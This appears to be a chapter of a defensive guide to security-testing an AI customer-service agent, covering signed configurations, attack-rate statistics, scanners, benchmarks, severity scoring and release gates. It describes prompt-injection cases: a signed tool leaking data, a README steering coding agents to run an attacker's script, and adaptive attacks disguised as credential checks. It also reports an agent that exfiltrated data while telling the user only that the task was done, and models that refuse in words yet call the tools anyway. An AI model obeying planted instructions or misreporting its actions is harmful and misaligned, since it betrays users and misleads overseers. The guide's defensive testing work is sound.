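A signature shows who approved a file, but the file may still be harmful. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a properly signed MCP tool that reads text from scanned documents. The tool did its job, but a hidden routine in it kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and attached it to a later request that should have contained only an invoice. The request went to the text-recognition service that the tool had permission to use.

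Aun and colleagues ran the tool under Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the files and network addresses a tool can reach. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server in every trial with its operating-system controls on, and in none with them off. The hidden routine leaked data in every trial under all seven configurations tested, whether those controls were on or off. The researchers also generated 91 variants of such attacks. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one.

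Their remedy is to run each call in fresh copies of the tool, each containing only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the other defences they compared leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The shop can test for the same fault without that system. The tester handles customer A's ticket and then customer B's through the same running copy of the email tool, then searches what the stand-in service received during B's ticket for a phrase from A's order.

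Approvers can also miss harmful content. The file that fooled Codex was long and boring, with the harmful part near the end, so a tired approver might have signed it. A harmful line is much easier to spot when approvers see only what has changed since the last approved version.

Someone who steals the signing key can approve any configuration. The shop can keep the key in a hardware device that signs without revealing it, though someone who controls the connected computer may still be able to request signatures. The shop can also require signatures from two of three approvers, each with their own key. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The chance is higher if the thefts aren't independent, for example if all three approvers use the same kind of laptop and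 open the same infected attachment.

Signing also can't cover text that the agent fetches while it runs. The AI Now Institute built an attack on Claude Code and Codex that targets users who ask the agent to check a third-party library for security problems. According to The Hacker News (2026), the library's README file recommended running a security script, and when the agent ran it, the script launched the attacker's program. Claude Code shows a warning before it accepts certain settings files from a new folder, but a README isn't one of them. A signature on the library wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could have signed it as its author. The shop's model also receives tickets and gift messages while it runs, so signing can't cover them either.

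### The cost of signing every change

If the shop changes its configuration five times a week and each review and signature takes ten minutes, the work takes about 43 hours a year. That is manageable, but the delay may matter more. If a courier goes on strike on a Saturday, somebody needs to update the agent's configuration before Monday, and an engineer who can't reach an approver will look for a way around the signature check.

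The shop can have its build system sign each change automatically once a second person has approved it in the code repository. This removes most of the manual work, but anyone who takes over the build system or weakens the repository's approval rules can produce valid signatures. The tester should try to get a change signed without a second person's approval, and try to change the approval rule from an ordinary engineer's account.

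Some changes need less scrutiny than others, so the shop could require two approvers for changes to tools, addresses and permissions, and one for changes to wording. A few facts can be kept outside the signed file if the harness accepts them only in a fixed form, such as a courier chosen from a list and a delay between one and fourteen days. A free-text notice would be more convenient, but anyone who can edit it could use it to instruct the model.

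### The file in the shared folder

Suppose 30 people can write to the shop's shared folder and two of them are supposed to approve changes to the agent.

| Event | Unsigned file | Signed file, verified at every load |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 30 changes the order API's address | The shared key goes to that person's server with the next lookup | The harness refuses the file |
| Someone restores last month's configuration | The agent runs on it | The harness refuses the old version |
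| Malware on one of the 30 computers deletes the file | The agent can't restart | The agent runs on its last approved copy |
| A thief steals one approver's key and edits the folder | The thief doesn't need the key | The change loads, unless the shop requires two signatures |
| An approver signs a harmful change without reading it | The change would have loaded anyway | The change loads |
| A customer hides instructions in a ticket | They reach the model | They reach the model |

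The shop can reduce the risk before it sets up signing. Limiting write access to the two approvers might take ten minutes. If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, this cuts the chance that an attacker compromises at least one account with write access from about 26% to about 2%. The engineers can then store a hash of the approved file elsewhere and set an alert for when the file no longer matches it, in line with NVIDIA's advice to monitor AGENTS.md files for unexpected changes. But the alert comes after the edit, and one ticket is enough to expose the key, so the harness still needs to verify a signature before it loads the file.

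Even with signing, the $100 limit should stay in the refund service. If it were in the configuration file, an approver could remove it by signing the wrong version.

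## How much evidence scanners and repeated attacks give

A few requests can show that the refund service enforces its $100 limit, because it answers the same request the same way every time. But the model may refuse a malicious ticket once and obey an identical one later, so testers have to measure how often an attack succeeds and work out how much that rate proves.

### Fixed controls and variable responses

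A fixed control is ordinary code that compares a request with a rule. To test the refund limit, the tester requests refunds of $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundary, such as writing "less than" where they meant "at most". An engineer can then read the code to confirm that the same comparison handles $7,000.

Some controls are small enough to test completely. For example, twelve agents, three services and four actions (read, create, change and delete) make 144 combinations. A script can try them all in a few minutes and compare the results with a list of what each agent should be able to do. A passing result covers every combination, but only for that version of the software, so the script should run again after each change.

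A few controls seem deterministic but depend on timing. When a tester sends twenty refunds at once to check the daily limit, the service may enforce the limit on one run and fail to on the next, so this test needs repeating, as tests of the model do.

For attacks on the model, OWASP asks testers to report how often each attack worked and the steps to reproduce it. It also asks them to test single messages and long conversations separately, because an attack that fails on the first turn may succeed by the tenth. In a test of long conversations, each trial is a complete new conversation.

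### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the tester sends 300 malicious tickets and none of them produces a false refund request. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

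Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Testers can also choose a higher confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for clinical trials in which no patient has had a side effect. At 99% confidence, 300 attempts with no successes give a bound of about 1.5%.

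A clean test of 300 attempts can't rule out a successful attack by someone who can also make 300 attempts. The test only bounds the success rate at 1%, and, as the first section showed, an attacker who files 300 tickets at that rate will probably succeed at least once.

Small tests are also poor at comparing two versions of a system. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports 43 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One succeeded with no added defence, and none did when the harness offered only the tools the user's request called for. By Shaw's slightly more cautious method, zero out of 43 leaves an upper limit of 8.2% on the success rate, so the difference could easily be chance. Shaw calculates that a tester needs 62 attacks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting even a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35%.

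The attempts also have to be independent. If the tester writes ten malicious tickets and sends each one 30 times, the 300 results give a good estimate for those ten tickets but much less evidence about an eleventh. For estimating how often a new ticket of the same kind would work, the sample size is closer to 10, and the bound is closer to 26%.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

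The bound applies to the kind of attack the tester sampled, but an attacker can look for a better one. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always work on the shop's agent and the rest never do. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a success rate of about 1%. An attacker may need around 100 tickets to find a wording that works, but every later ticket with that wording will succeed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers proposed variations, scored how well each one worked and refined the best ones. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded.

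Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks got past them, compared with more than 95% of adaptive attacks. One successful attack presented its malicious steps as a credential check the agent had to finish before starting the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the agent treated the check as part of that request.

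These rates don't carry over to a current model, because the defences protected older models and the attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a filter's confidence score. A different defence held up better in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), where a second model rewrites each tool result to remove any planted instructions. It stopped all of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but 30% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could learn from the defence's responses. The shop should still expect its own rate of successful attacks to rise when someone studies its defences.

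It isn't clear whether people or programs make better attackers. On a subset of their scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a competition with more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time. But *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The results may be compatible, since a group succeeds on a scenario if any one member does. A company that can hire only one person for two days should probably run the automated attacks first, then give that person the results and a full description of the defences.

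The tester should report fixed and adaptive attacks separately. For fixed attacks, "no successes in 300 attacks, 95% upper bound 1%" is a fair statement. For adaptive attacks, the tester should state what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had and how many scenarios it broke, because a single percentage would leave out all three.

### What a code scanner finds

A static scanner reads code and settings without running them. AGENT AUDIT, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, is a free scanner for agents. It passes each file to one or more of four scanners, which cover Python code, secrets, MCP settings and excessive privileges. It then applies 57 rules and removes duplicate reports.

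The Python scanner looks for a route from untrusted input to a dangerous function:

1. It marks the places where untrusted values enter, such as a function's parameters, the model's output and data from web requests.
2. It follows those values through the function's code.
3. It looks for steps that might make them safe, such as putting quotation marks around text before a command uses it.
4. It reports a fault if a value can reach an operation that runs code, starts a program or queries a database.

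Suppose the shop adds a tool that reads customers' spreadsheets and passes each formula to eval(), a Python function that runs text as code. A customer could then write a "formula" that copies files. The scanner should catch this because the data passes from the parameter to eval() within one function.

AGENT AUDIT doesn't trace values from one function to another. If the tool passes the formula to a helper function that calls eval(), the scanner can't detect that the formula reaches eval(). It may still flag the helper, because it treats the helper's own parameters as untrusted, but with less confidence.

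The secret scanner checks for more than 40 patterns of keys and tokens, and is designed to ignore placeholders such as "your-key-here". The MCP scanner reads nine settings file formats and flags problems such as broad file access, unverified servers and missing authentication. The privilege scanner looks for risks such as programs that can gain administrator rights without a password.

**Confidence tiers.** Each report gets a score between 0 and 1, which puts it in one of four tiers.

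| Tier | Score | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK | 0.92 or more | A fault that needs immediate action |
| WARN | 0.60 to 0.92 | A probable fault |
| INFO | 0.30 to 0.60 | Worth knowing |
| SUPPRESSED | Below 0.30 | Probably a false alarm |

The scanner gives a fault a starting score of 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 inside an ordinary one, so moving eval() into a helper could lower the report from WARN to INFO. If the scanner sees a step that might make the input safe, such as a check of the value's type, it multiplies the score by 0.2. This takes a fault in a tool function from 0.90 to 0.18, which is in the suppressed tier. Checking that a formula is text doesn't keep out malicious code, because that is also text. Testers should therefore read the suppressed reports for any tool that runs code.

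Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment, without a formal model. A score of 0.92 doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the fault is real.

Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 22 samples with 42 known faults and used it to compare AGENT AUDIT with two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit.

| | AGENT AUDIT | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
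| Faults missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |

AGENT AUDIT found 95% of the 42 faults in the benchmark, and 87% of its reports were correct. But the same three people built the scanner and the benchmark, so the benchmark probably favours the kinds of fault they had already written rules for. Ten of the faults concern MCP settings, which the other two scanners have no rules for. AGENT AUDIT's lead over those scanners could be much smaller on an independent benchmark.

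Bandit's hits and misses sum to 37 instead of 42, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the missing five. They report that Bandit found 29.7% of the faults, which is 11 out of 37. Out of 42, it would be 26.2%. The ranking is the same with either total.

AGENT AUDIT scans 22,000 lines in less than a second, so the shop could run it after every change. It might find the order API's key if an engineer had written it into the configuration file, but it would probably not reveal that twelve agents share the key. It would probably also miss the uncapped refund, because every line of a refund function with no limit can look harmless.

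### What PyRIT automates

Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on the running model. The tester supplies a goal and a set of attack prompts. PyRIT sends the prompts and can use a second model to rewrite an attack after each refusal. Another model then scores each reply as yes or no, or from 1 to 5, and PyRIT logs the whole exchange. It can send thousands of prompts this way.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT is strong at this kind of work but needs an expert to use it. PyRIT has no official library of attacks, so the tester has to write or collect them. Many models refuse to write attacks, and the quality of both attacks and scores depends on which models the tester chooses. PyRIT also can't follow changes in an agent's memory or test several agents together.

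PyRIT scores replies without access to tool calls, so it can raise false alarms as well as miss attacks. A sample report in the evaluation lists the prompt "Grant root access" as a vulnerability. A model with no tool for granting access could write "Access granted" and get the same score.

The shop's tester can fix this by giving each attempt its own ticket number. After every attempt, a script looks up that number in the stand-in payment service's ledger and in the test mailbox, and saves the results alongside PyRIT's score. If the score disagrees with the ledger and mailbox, the tester uses the ledger and mailbox to judge whether the attack had an effect.

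### What each method can and cannot see

| Method | What it can see | What it can't see | Best use in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanning | Dangerous code, exposed secrets and risky settings, even in tools the agent rarely calls | The model's behaviour, live permissions and most missing business rules | Finding a key in the configuration file |
| Automated attacks | How often the model gives in to many different wordings | Effects that nobody has connected to the scoring | Measuring how often a malicious ticket produces a refund request |
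| Benchmarks | How models and harnesses compare on the same cases | The shop's own tools, limits and data | Narrowing the choice of model and harness |
| Human penetration testing | Unusual combinations of faults and abuses of business rules | Rare failures that take thousands of runs to appear | Getting from a gift message to another customer's order |

Human testers are especially useful when an attack needs knowledge from outside the system. For example, IBM's testers used little-known features of two permitted commands to run their own code. But testers are expensive, and two good ones may find different faults in the same week. It makes sense to run the scanner and the direct checks of fixed controls first, so that testers don't spend paid days finding an exposed key.

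### A benchmark that varies the harness

Most benchmarks compare models in one harness. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness. It ran four models in each of three harnesses: OpenClaw (the personal assistant that IBM's testers had reviewed), Hermes and Nanobot. It ran two more models in OpenClaw only.

The benchmark's 128 cases cover setting up the harness, adding extensions, routine work, saving information, taking high-impact actions and recovering from an incident. In each case, the user sends three messages about an ordinary task, and something the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times, each time in a fresh environment with no outside network access, for 384 runs per combination. Another model, GPT-5.4, then used the record of each run, including the tool calls and the changes they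 made, to judge whether the agent had completed the task and whether the attack had succeeded.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded for the four models that ran in all three harnesses.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

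Attacks on GLM-5.2 were more than four times as likely to succeed in the OpenClaw harness as in Nanobot. MiniMax M3 was the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. No harness was safest for every model, so a buyer who chooses a model and harness separately may not get the safest combination.

Task completion was not evidence of safety, since the agent in OpenClaw completed the user's task but behaved unsafely in 59% of runs. Attacks during harness set-up had the highest average success rate in all three harnesses, often because the agent changed a sensitive setting while doing work the user had authorised.

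In 89.7% of 360 sampled runs, the judging model and rule-based checks agreed on whether the attack had succeeded. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap. Bai and colleagues suggest the gap arises because the harnesses give the model different information about where text came from and what the user authorised, but they caution that individual runs can't prove this.

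*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) gives more direct evidence from attacks hidden in the setup instructions that coding agents follow. The experiment changed only the harness and kept the model and the attack the same. Claude Code did better against one attack because it pauses before running a command, which gives the model a chance to respond to anything it has flagged as suspicious. Copilot CLI did better against a variant because its standing instructions emphasize security more.

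The shop can use such benchmarks to shortlist candidates. It should then run the same attacks on each one in the shop's own harness, with the shop's own tools, because a score from OpenClaw may be far too high or too low for that setup.

### Results that mislead

A model's refusal doesn't prove that a control works, because the model can refuse in words and still make the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of a model that won't describe how to get at patient records but queries them when it has the tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in ordinary chat was a poor guide to what it did with tools. In the worst case, the gap between the two reached 66% of the requests refused in chat.

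An agent that recognises an attack may still fail to stop it. In Bai and colleagues' tests, MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. Even when an agent refuses and makes no tool call, the run doesn't test whether the refund service enforces its limit.

**An attack can fail because the test is broken.** Shaw audited an existing benchmark whose harness planted the malicious text only if a description field exactly matched one of four phrases. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. No error appeared, and the harness counted all 43 as attempts.

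An agent can also have a low attack success rate because its tools are broken or its model fails to call them. Shaw gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ten trivial tasks that required a tool, and it failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool requests. An agent like that will never send an attacker any data, and a careless tester could mistake this for security.

The shop's tester can catch both problems by putting a distinctive phrase in every malicious ticket and searching for it in the text that the harness sent to the model. The tester should also make a normal $40 refund immediately before and after each batch of attacks. If the second refund fails, something broke during the batch, and the tester has to repeat those attacks.

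The benchmark that Shaw audited exaggerated the danger by counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task needed the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by looking at what the agent had asked the tool to do, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* examined a benchmark with a different flaw. It forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection, and letting the agent choose its own tools cut the success rate from about 70% to 9.25%.

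Relying on the agent's own account can hide a successful attack. In the one attack that worked against GPT-5.6 Terra in Shaw's tests, the agent sent the data out and told the user only that the task was complete, so a scorer that read only the reply would have recorded the attack as failed.

To avoid these mistakes, the tester can record how far each attempt got. The table does this for a $500 refund requested without approval.

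| What the records show | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The malicious text never reached the model | Nothing, because the attack didn't take place |
| The model read the text and requested no refund | The model resisted this attempt; the limit is untested |
| The model requested the refund and the tool crashed | The attack fooled the model; the limit is untested |
| The refund service refused because of the limit, and the ledger didn't change | The attack fooled the model, and the limit held |
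| The agent said it had refused, but the ledger shows a payment | The attack succeeded |

Leaked information is harder to check than the exact amounts of money in a ledger, because an agent can reword it. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents kept private information within the right group of people, and compared its scoring methods with human reviewers on 192 runs. Automatic rules raised no false alarms but caught only a third of the violations. Combining the rules with a model's review of the records caught all the violations, with a few false alarms.

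A search of the shop's test mailbox for customer B's exact address would therefore miss an email that says "the blue house opposite the station". The tester can also have a model read the outgoing messages, then check by hand every message that either method flags.

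## Rating findings and blocking deployment

Suppose the tests show that the order API returns any customer's record and the refund service pays any amount, but the shop's manager still wants the agent live by Friday. Whether to deploy should depend on how severe each finding is and on rules the shop agreed before anyone saw the results.

### What makes a finding severe

Four questions settle most ratings:

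- What is the worst harm that someone can complete?
- Who can trigger it?
- How reliably does it work?
- Can the shop undo it?

A finding's rating depends first on the harm the attack caused. If a hijacked agent requests a $500 refund and the refund service refuses, no money has moved. OpenAI also rates incidents by their blast radius and completed effect, and it asks what remains active and whether other deployments are exposed.

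The shop should treat an attack through the model as reliable if the attacker can easily keep retrying it, even if it works only once in 1,000 tickets.

The shop might use the scale below. The thresholds are invented, and a bank or a hospital would choose different ones.

| Level | Harm still possible with every enforced control working |
|---|---|
| Critical | Personal data of more than 1,000 customers, a loss above $50,000, or control of the agent's instructions or tools |
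| High | Data of 21 to 1,000 customers, or a loss of $10,000 to $50,000 |
| Medium | Data of 1 to 20 customers, or a loss of $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | No personal data and a smaller loss |

The rating drops one level for each separate failure that has to happen first, such as a stolen key. It also drops one level if the shop can fully undo the harm within a day, as with a ticket the agent closed by mistake. The model's resistance to attack doesn't lower the rating.

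### One finding under three systems

The **Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)** rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident teams. The base score reflects both how an attacker gets in and what the attacker gains.

An attacker exploiting the missing customer check in the order API works over the internet, needs no special access or help from another person, and can read everything. The CVSS vector is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which scores 8.7. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, puts scores of 7.0 to 8.9 in the High band and 9.0 or more in the Critical band.

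CVSS scores are based on expert opinion. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that about 15 million combinations of values fall into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and the method used to rank chess players turned their comparisons into a ranking. A score of 8.7 therefore shows where a flaw falls in that ranking and does not measure how likely an attack is. NVD states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

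Several facts that matter for an agent have little or no effect on the score:

- The number of attempts doesn't affect attack complexity. A scorer could argue that the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which would lower the score to 8.2, but it would be 8.2 whether the attack worked one time in two or one in a thousand.
- The number of customers affected and the money lost are outside the system's scope.
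- An optional metric covers recovery, but optional metrics never change the score.

**AIVSS.** OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents that starts from CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March. It adds to the CVSS score according to how much freedom the agent has:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

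B is the CVSS version 4.0 score, and F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 for one with a demonstrated exploit and 0.5 for a theoretical one. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

The table scores the shop's agent before any fixes.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It issues refunds and sends email without a person |
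| Tools | 1.0 | It has only three tools, but nothing limits the amount or the customer |
| Language | 1.0 | A ticket in ordinary English leads directly to tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on the ticket and the order records only |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same ticket can lead to different actions, with no firm limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs exist but don't show which agent acted |
| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers only within a session |
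| Identity | 0.0 | It always uses the same key |
| Multi-agent | 0.0 | It doesn't work with other agents |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It can't change its own instructions or tools |

The factors add up to 5.5. The tester has demonstrated the attack and nothing mitigates it, so the score is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97, or 9.4, which is Critical.

AIVSS helps show when the agent's freedom is the main problem. The score for one of OWASP's worked examples, in which an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, since patching the small technical flaw would barely help.

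But the formula separates findings poorly. OWASP's ten worked examples spread across all four CVSS bands, but under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. With the shop's factors and no mitigation, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 would get 5.8, so the shop would have no Low findings.

The mitigation factor has the opposite problem, because the score depends heavily on one label. If an assessor calls the mitigation strong, the highest possible score is 6.7, which is Medium, and the shop's 9.4 becomes 6.3. OWASP requires evidence that a strong mitigation works under real conditions, and describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional. It also advises against averaging scores or treating small differences within a band as meaningful.

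**Blast radius.** OpenAI asks what the agent can affect, which actions it can complete before another party has to decide, and how hard the effects are to reverse. Here the agent can affect 200,000 customers' records and complete every action before another party has to decide, and the effects are impossible to reverse. This is Critical on the shop's scale.

| System | Order API finding | Main strength | Main weakness |
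|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 8.7, High | Other companies and suppliers understand it | It ignores money, customer numbers and repeated attempts |
| AIVSS | 9.4, Critical | It includes the agent's freedom to act | It pushes most unmitigated findings into the top bands |
| Blast radius | 200,000 records, Critical | It describes the harm in terms a manager can judge | Each company has to set its own thresholds |

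The shop should probably base the release decision on blast radius. When it reports a flaw to a supplier, it can add a CVSS score with the full list of values behind it. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include that list.

### Confidence that a finding is real

A scanner may report a Critical fault that does not exist. CVSS used to include a metric for confidence that a reported fault is real, but version 4.0 dropped it, as *CVSS V4.0* from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, notes. Teams therefore have to record that confidence separately.

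Three levels are enough:

- **Suspected:** a scanner or a person reading the code has reported the fault, and nobody has tried it.
- **Likely:** a test produced the harm once, or the code clearly allows it.
- **Demonstrated:** a second person has repeated the test, and the ledger, mailbox or service log shows the harm.

It is better to check an uncertain Critical report than to multiply its severity by its confidence, which would give a Critical fault with a 30% chance of being real about the same score as a certain but trivial one. The shop could let a suspected Critical or High fault hold the release for one working day while someone tries to demonstrate it. AGENT AUDIT's BLOCK and WARN tiers, described in the previous section, can prompt that check but shouldn't decide its result.

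Confidence in a finding also differs from the reliability of the attack. If one malicious ticket in 300 led to a payment and the ledger shows it, the tester can be certain of the finding even though the attack usually fails. The record should include the number of attempts, so that nobody closes the finding after failing to reproduce the attack three times.

### The release gate as a procedure

A release gate turns ratings into a decision. The shop's gate could work like this:

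1. **Fix the candidate.** The engineers list the exact model, harness, tools, credential scopes and configuration they want to release. Any later change makes a new candidate.
2. **Run the required tests.** These cover the refund limits, access to other customers' records, the search for secrets, token expiry and revocation, configuration signatures, the sandbox if there is one, and attacks through tickets. The team also rehearses stopping the agent and revoking its access. A test that nobody ran counts as a failure.
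3. **Rate the findings.** The tester assigns severity and confidence. The delivery team can dispute a rating in writing but can't change it.
4. **Apply the blocking rules.**
5. **Decide on restrictions** for whatever remains.
6. **Sign the approval.** It names the candidate, the restrictions and an expiry date.

Some conditions should always block a release, whatever the deadline:

- A demonstrated or likely finding is Critical or High.
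- A required test failed, or an ordinary $40 refund failed during testing.
- The configuration is unsigned or differs from the tested one.
- Nobody can stop the agent and revoke its access within the agreed time.
- The logs can't show which agent acted and for whom.

Other conditions allow a restricted release. After a Medium finding, the shop might lower the refund limit or have a person approve each email until the engineers fix the problem. If the automated attacks often cause the model to request false refunds, but the service rejects every one above the limit, the shop might release the agent with a lower cap on total daily refunds.

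OWASP suggests a governance board that decides which kinds of agent a company may run, and a separate committee that classifies each system as high, moderate or low risk. Higher-risk systems get deeper testing and may need the board's approval. OWASP lets each company set the exact score that blocks a release. The invented shop doesn't need two committees. Its tester can rate the findings, the head of customer service can accept the remaining risk within the rules, and a security reviewer outside the delivery team can sign.

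A finding can be closed only after someone other than the engineer who fixed the fault repeats the original attack on the new candidate and tries close variants, such as using the search operation instead of the single-order lookup. That person also checks that normal requests still work. The record of the finding must include the service's own log of the refusal and the hash of the tested configuration.

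Attacks through the model need a larger retest. If 1% of malicious tickets succeeded before the fix, a retest of 30 would probably show no successes even if the fix did nothing, so the tester should send about 300. If the fault was a missing limit, adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't close the finding, even if the model then refuses every malicious ticket, because the limit is still missing.

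### Where the gate is enforced

A written procedure can't stop someone with the production server password from deploying an unapproved release. The organization should enforce the approval requirement in the build pipeline, the software that assembles and deploys each release. The pipeline checks for a signed approval that matches the exact release candidate and stops the deployment if there is none.

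The configuration needs a second check when the agent starts, because an engineer may deploy by hand during an outage or someone may edit the configuration after the pipeline has finished. The system that launches the agent checks the signatures again and refuses any configuration that is unsigned or unapproved, or whose approval has expired or belongs to another agent. If this were the only check, the team would not learn about a missing approval until the agent failed to start.

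An agent that runs for months may start with a valid approval and keep running long after that approval expires. This is similar to the problem of cached permissions in the Australian Signals Directorate's support-ticket scenario. The shop could repeat the approval check every hour, while the order API and refund service keep checking each request.

The gate needs tests of its own, with harmless changes:

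- Deploy a candidate without an approval, first through the pipeline and then by hand.
- Reuse last month's approval for a new candidate.
- Delete the result of one required test and try to get a signature.
- Let an approval expire while the agent is running.
- Make the approval service unavailable. No new release should go through.

### Admitting a tool with restrictions

A supplier's tool may be too powerful to admit freely, even if it is too useful to reject. *ToolGuardian* (2026) proposes that a company reviewing a supplier's tool choose one of four outcomes: reject it, admit it with restrictions, admit it with a warning, or admit it without conditions.

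The system collects evidence about a tool at four depths. It reads the tool's description, records its requests to the operating system, runs it in a mock environment to observe its effects, and analyses its source code. The system then applies fixed logical rules to decide the outcome. The evaluation used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions and visible functions.

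| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus operating system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The third row had the best accuracy, 88%. That figure counts a restricted tool as admitted, so all eight harmless tools count as correct decisions even though they all got in with conditions. The other two malicious tools in that row also got in, with a restriction or a warning, so a restriction has to hold even if the tool is malicious.

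More evidence didn't always improve the decisions. The source code of a harmless terminal program showed that it could run other programs and capture the screen, so the rules rejected it. A different version of the system, which added up risk scores, caught all eight malicious tools at the deepest level but also rejected five harmless ones.

*ToolGuardian* also checks each call while the agent works, and it classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. The same people wrote the scenarios and the rules, so this mostly shows that the rules work as intended. Without the rules about combinations, the score-based version wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. Sixteen tools are too few to predict error rates elsewhere.

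Under a restricted admission, the shop could connect the email supplier's server with only the function that sends a single message enabled, once the tester has confirmed that the other functions are blocked.

### The four faults before and after fixes

The table rates the agent as the engineers first built it.

| Fault | Worst completed harm | Who can trigger it | How reliably | Can the shop undo it? | CVSS base score | Shop's rating |
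|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund cap | $250,000 lost | Anyone who can file a ticket | Sometimes, with cheap retries | Rarely | 8.7 | Critical |
| No customer check in the order API | 200,000 records exposed | The same people, or anyone with the key | Every time a request reaches the API | No | 8.7 | Critical |
| Shared year-long key | 200,000 records exposed | A thief who copies it from any of twelve agents | Every time, for up to a year | No | No clear score | High |
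| Unsigned configuration | Control of the agent, and theft of the key | Any of 30 people with write access | At the next restart | Only partly | 9.3 | Critical |

All four findings block the release. The key rates one level lower because an attacker has to steal it first. If the tester finds the key somewhere that a malicious ticket can make the agent read, no other failure is needed, and the rating becomes Critical.

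CVSS is hard to apply to a stolen API key because it scores only what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw, and whoever holds the key already has its access. It also has no metric for how long a stolen key keeps working, so a token that expires in fifteen minutes can score the same as a key that lasts a year.

The engineers apply the fixes from the earlier sections, and the tester repeats the tests.

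| Fix | Worst harm left | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund and $3,000 a day, with up to $5,000 more a day on approval | $8,000 lost in a day | Medium |
| A customer check in every operation that returns orders | One customer's record for each hijacked ticket | Medium |
| Separate 15-minute tokens, each limited to one customer | One customer's record, after a theft | Low |
| A signature check at every load, with two approvers for changes to tools, addresses and permissions | Control of the agent, after the theft of two signing keys | Medium |

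The CVSS scores for the refund and order API findings fall from 8.7 to 6.9. No finding blocks the release any longer, and the shop could launch the agent with restrictions.

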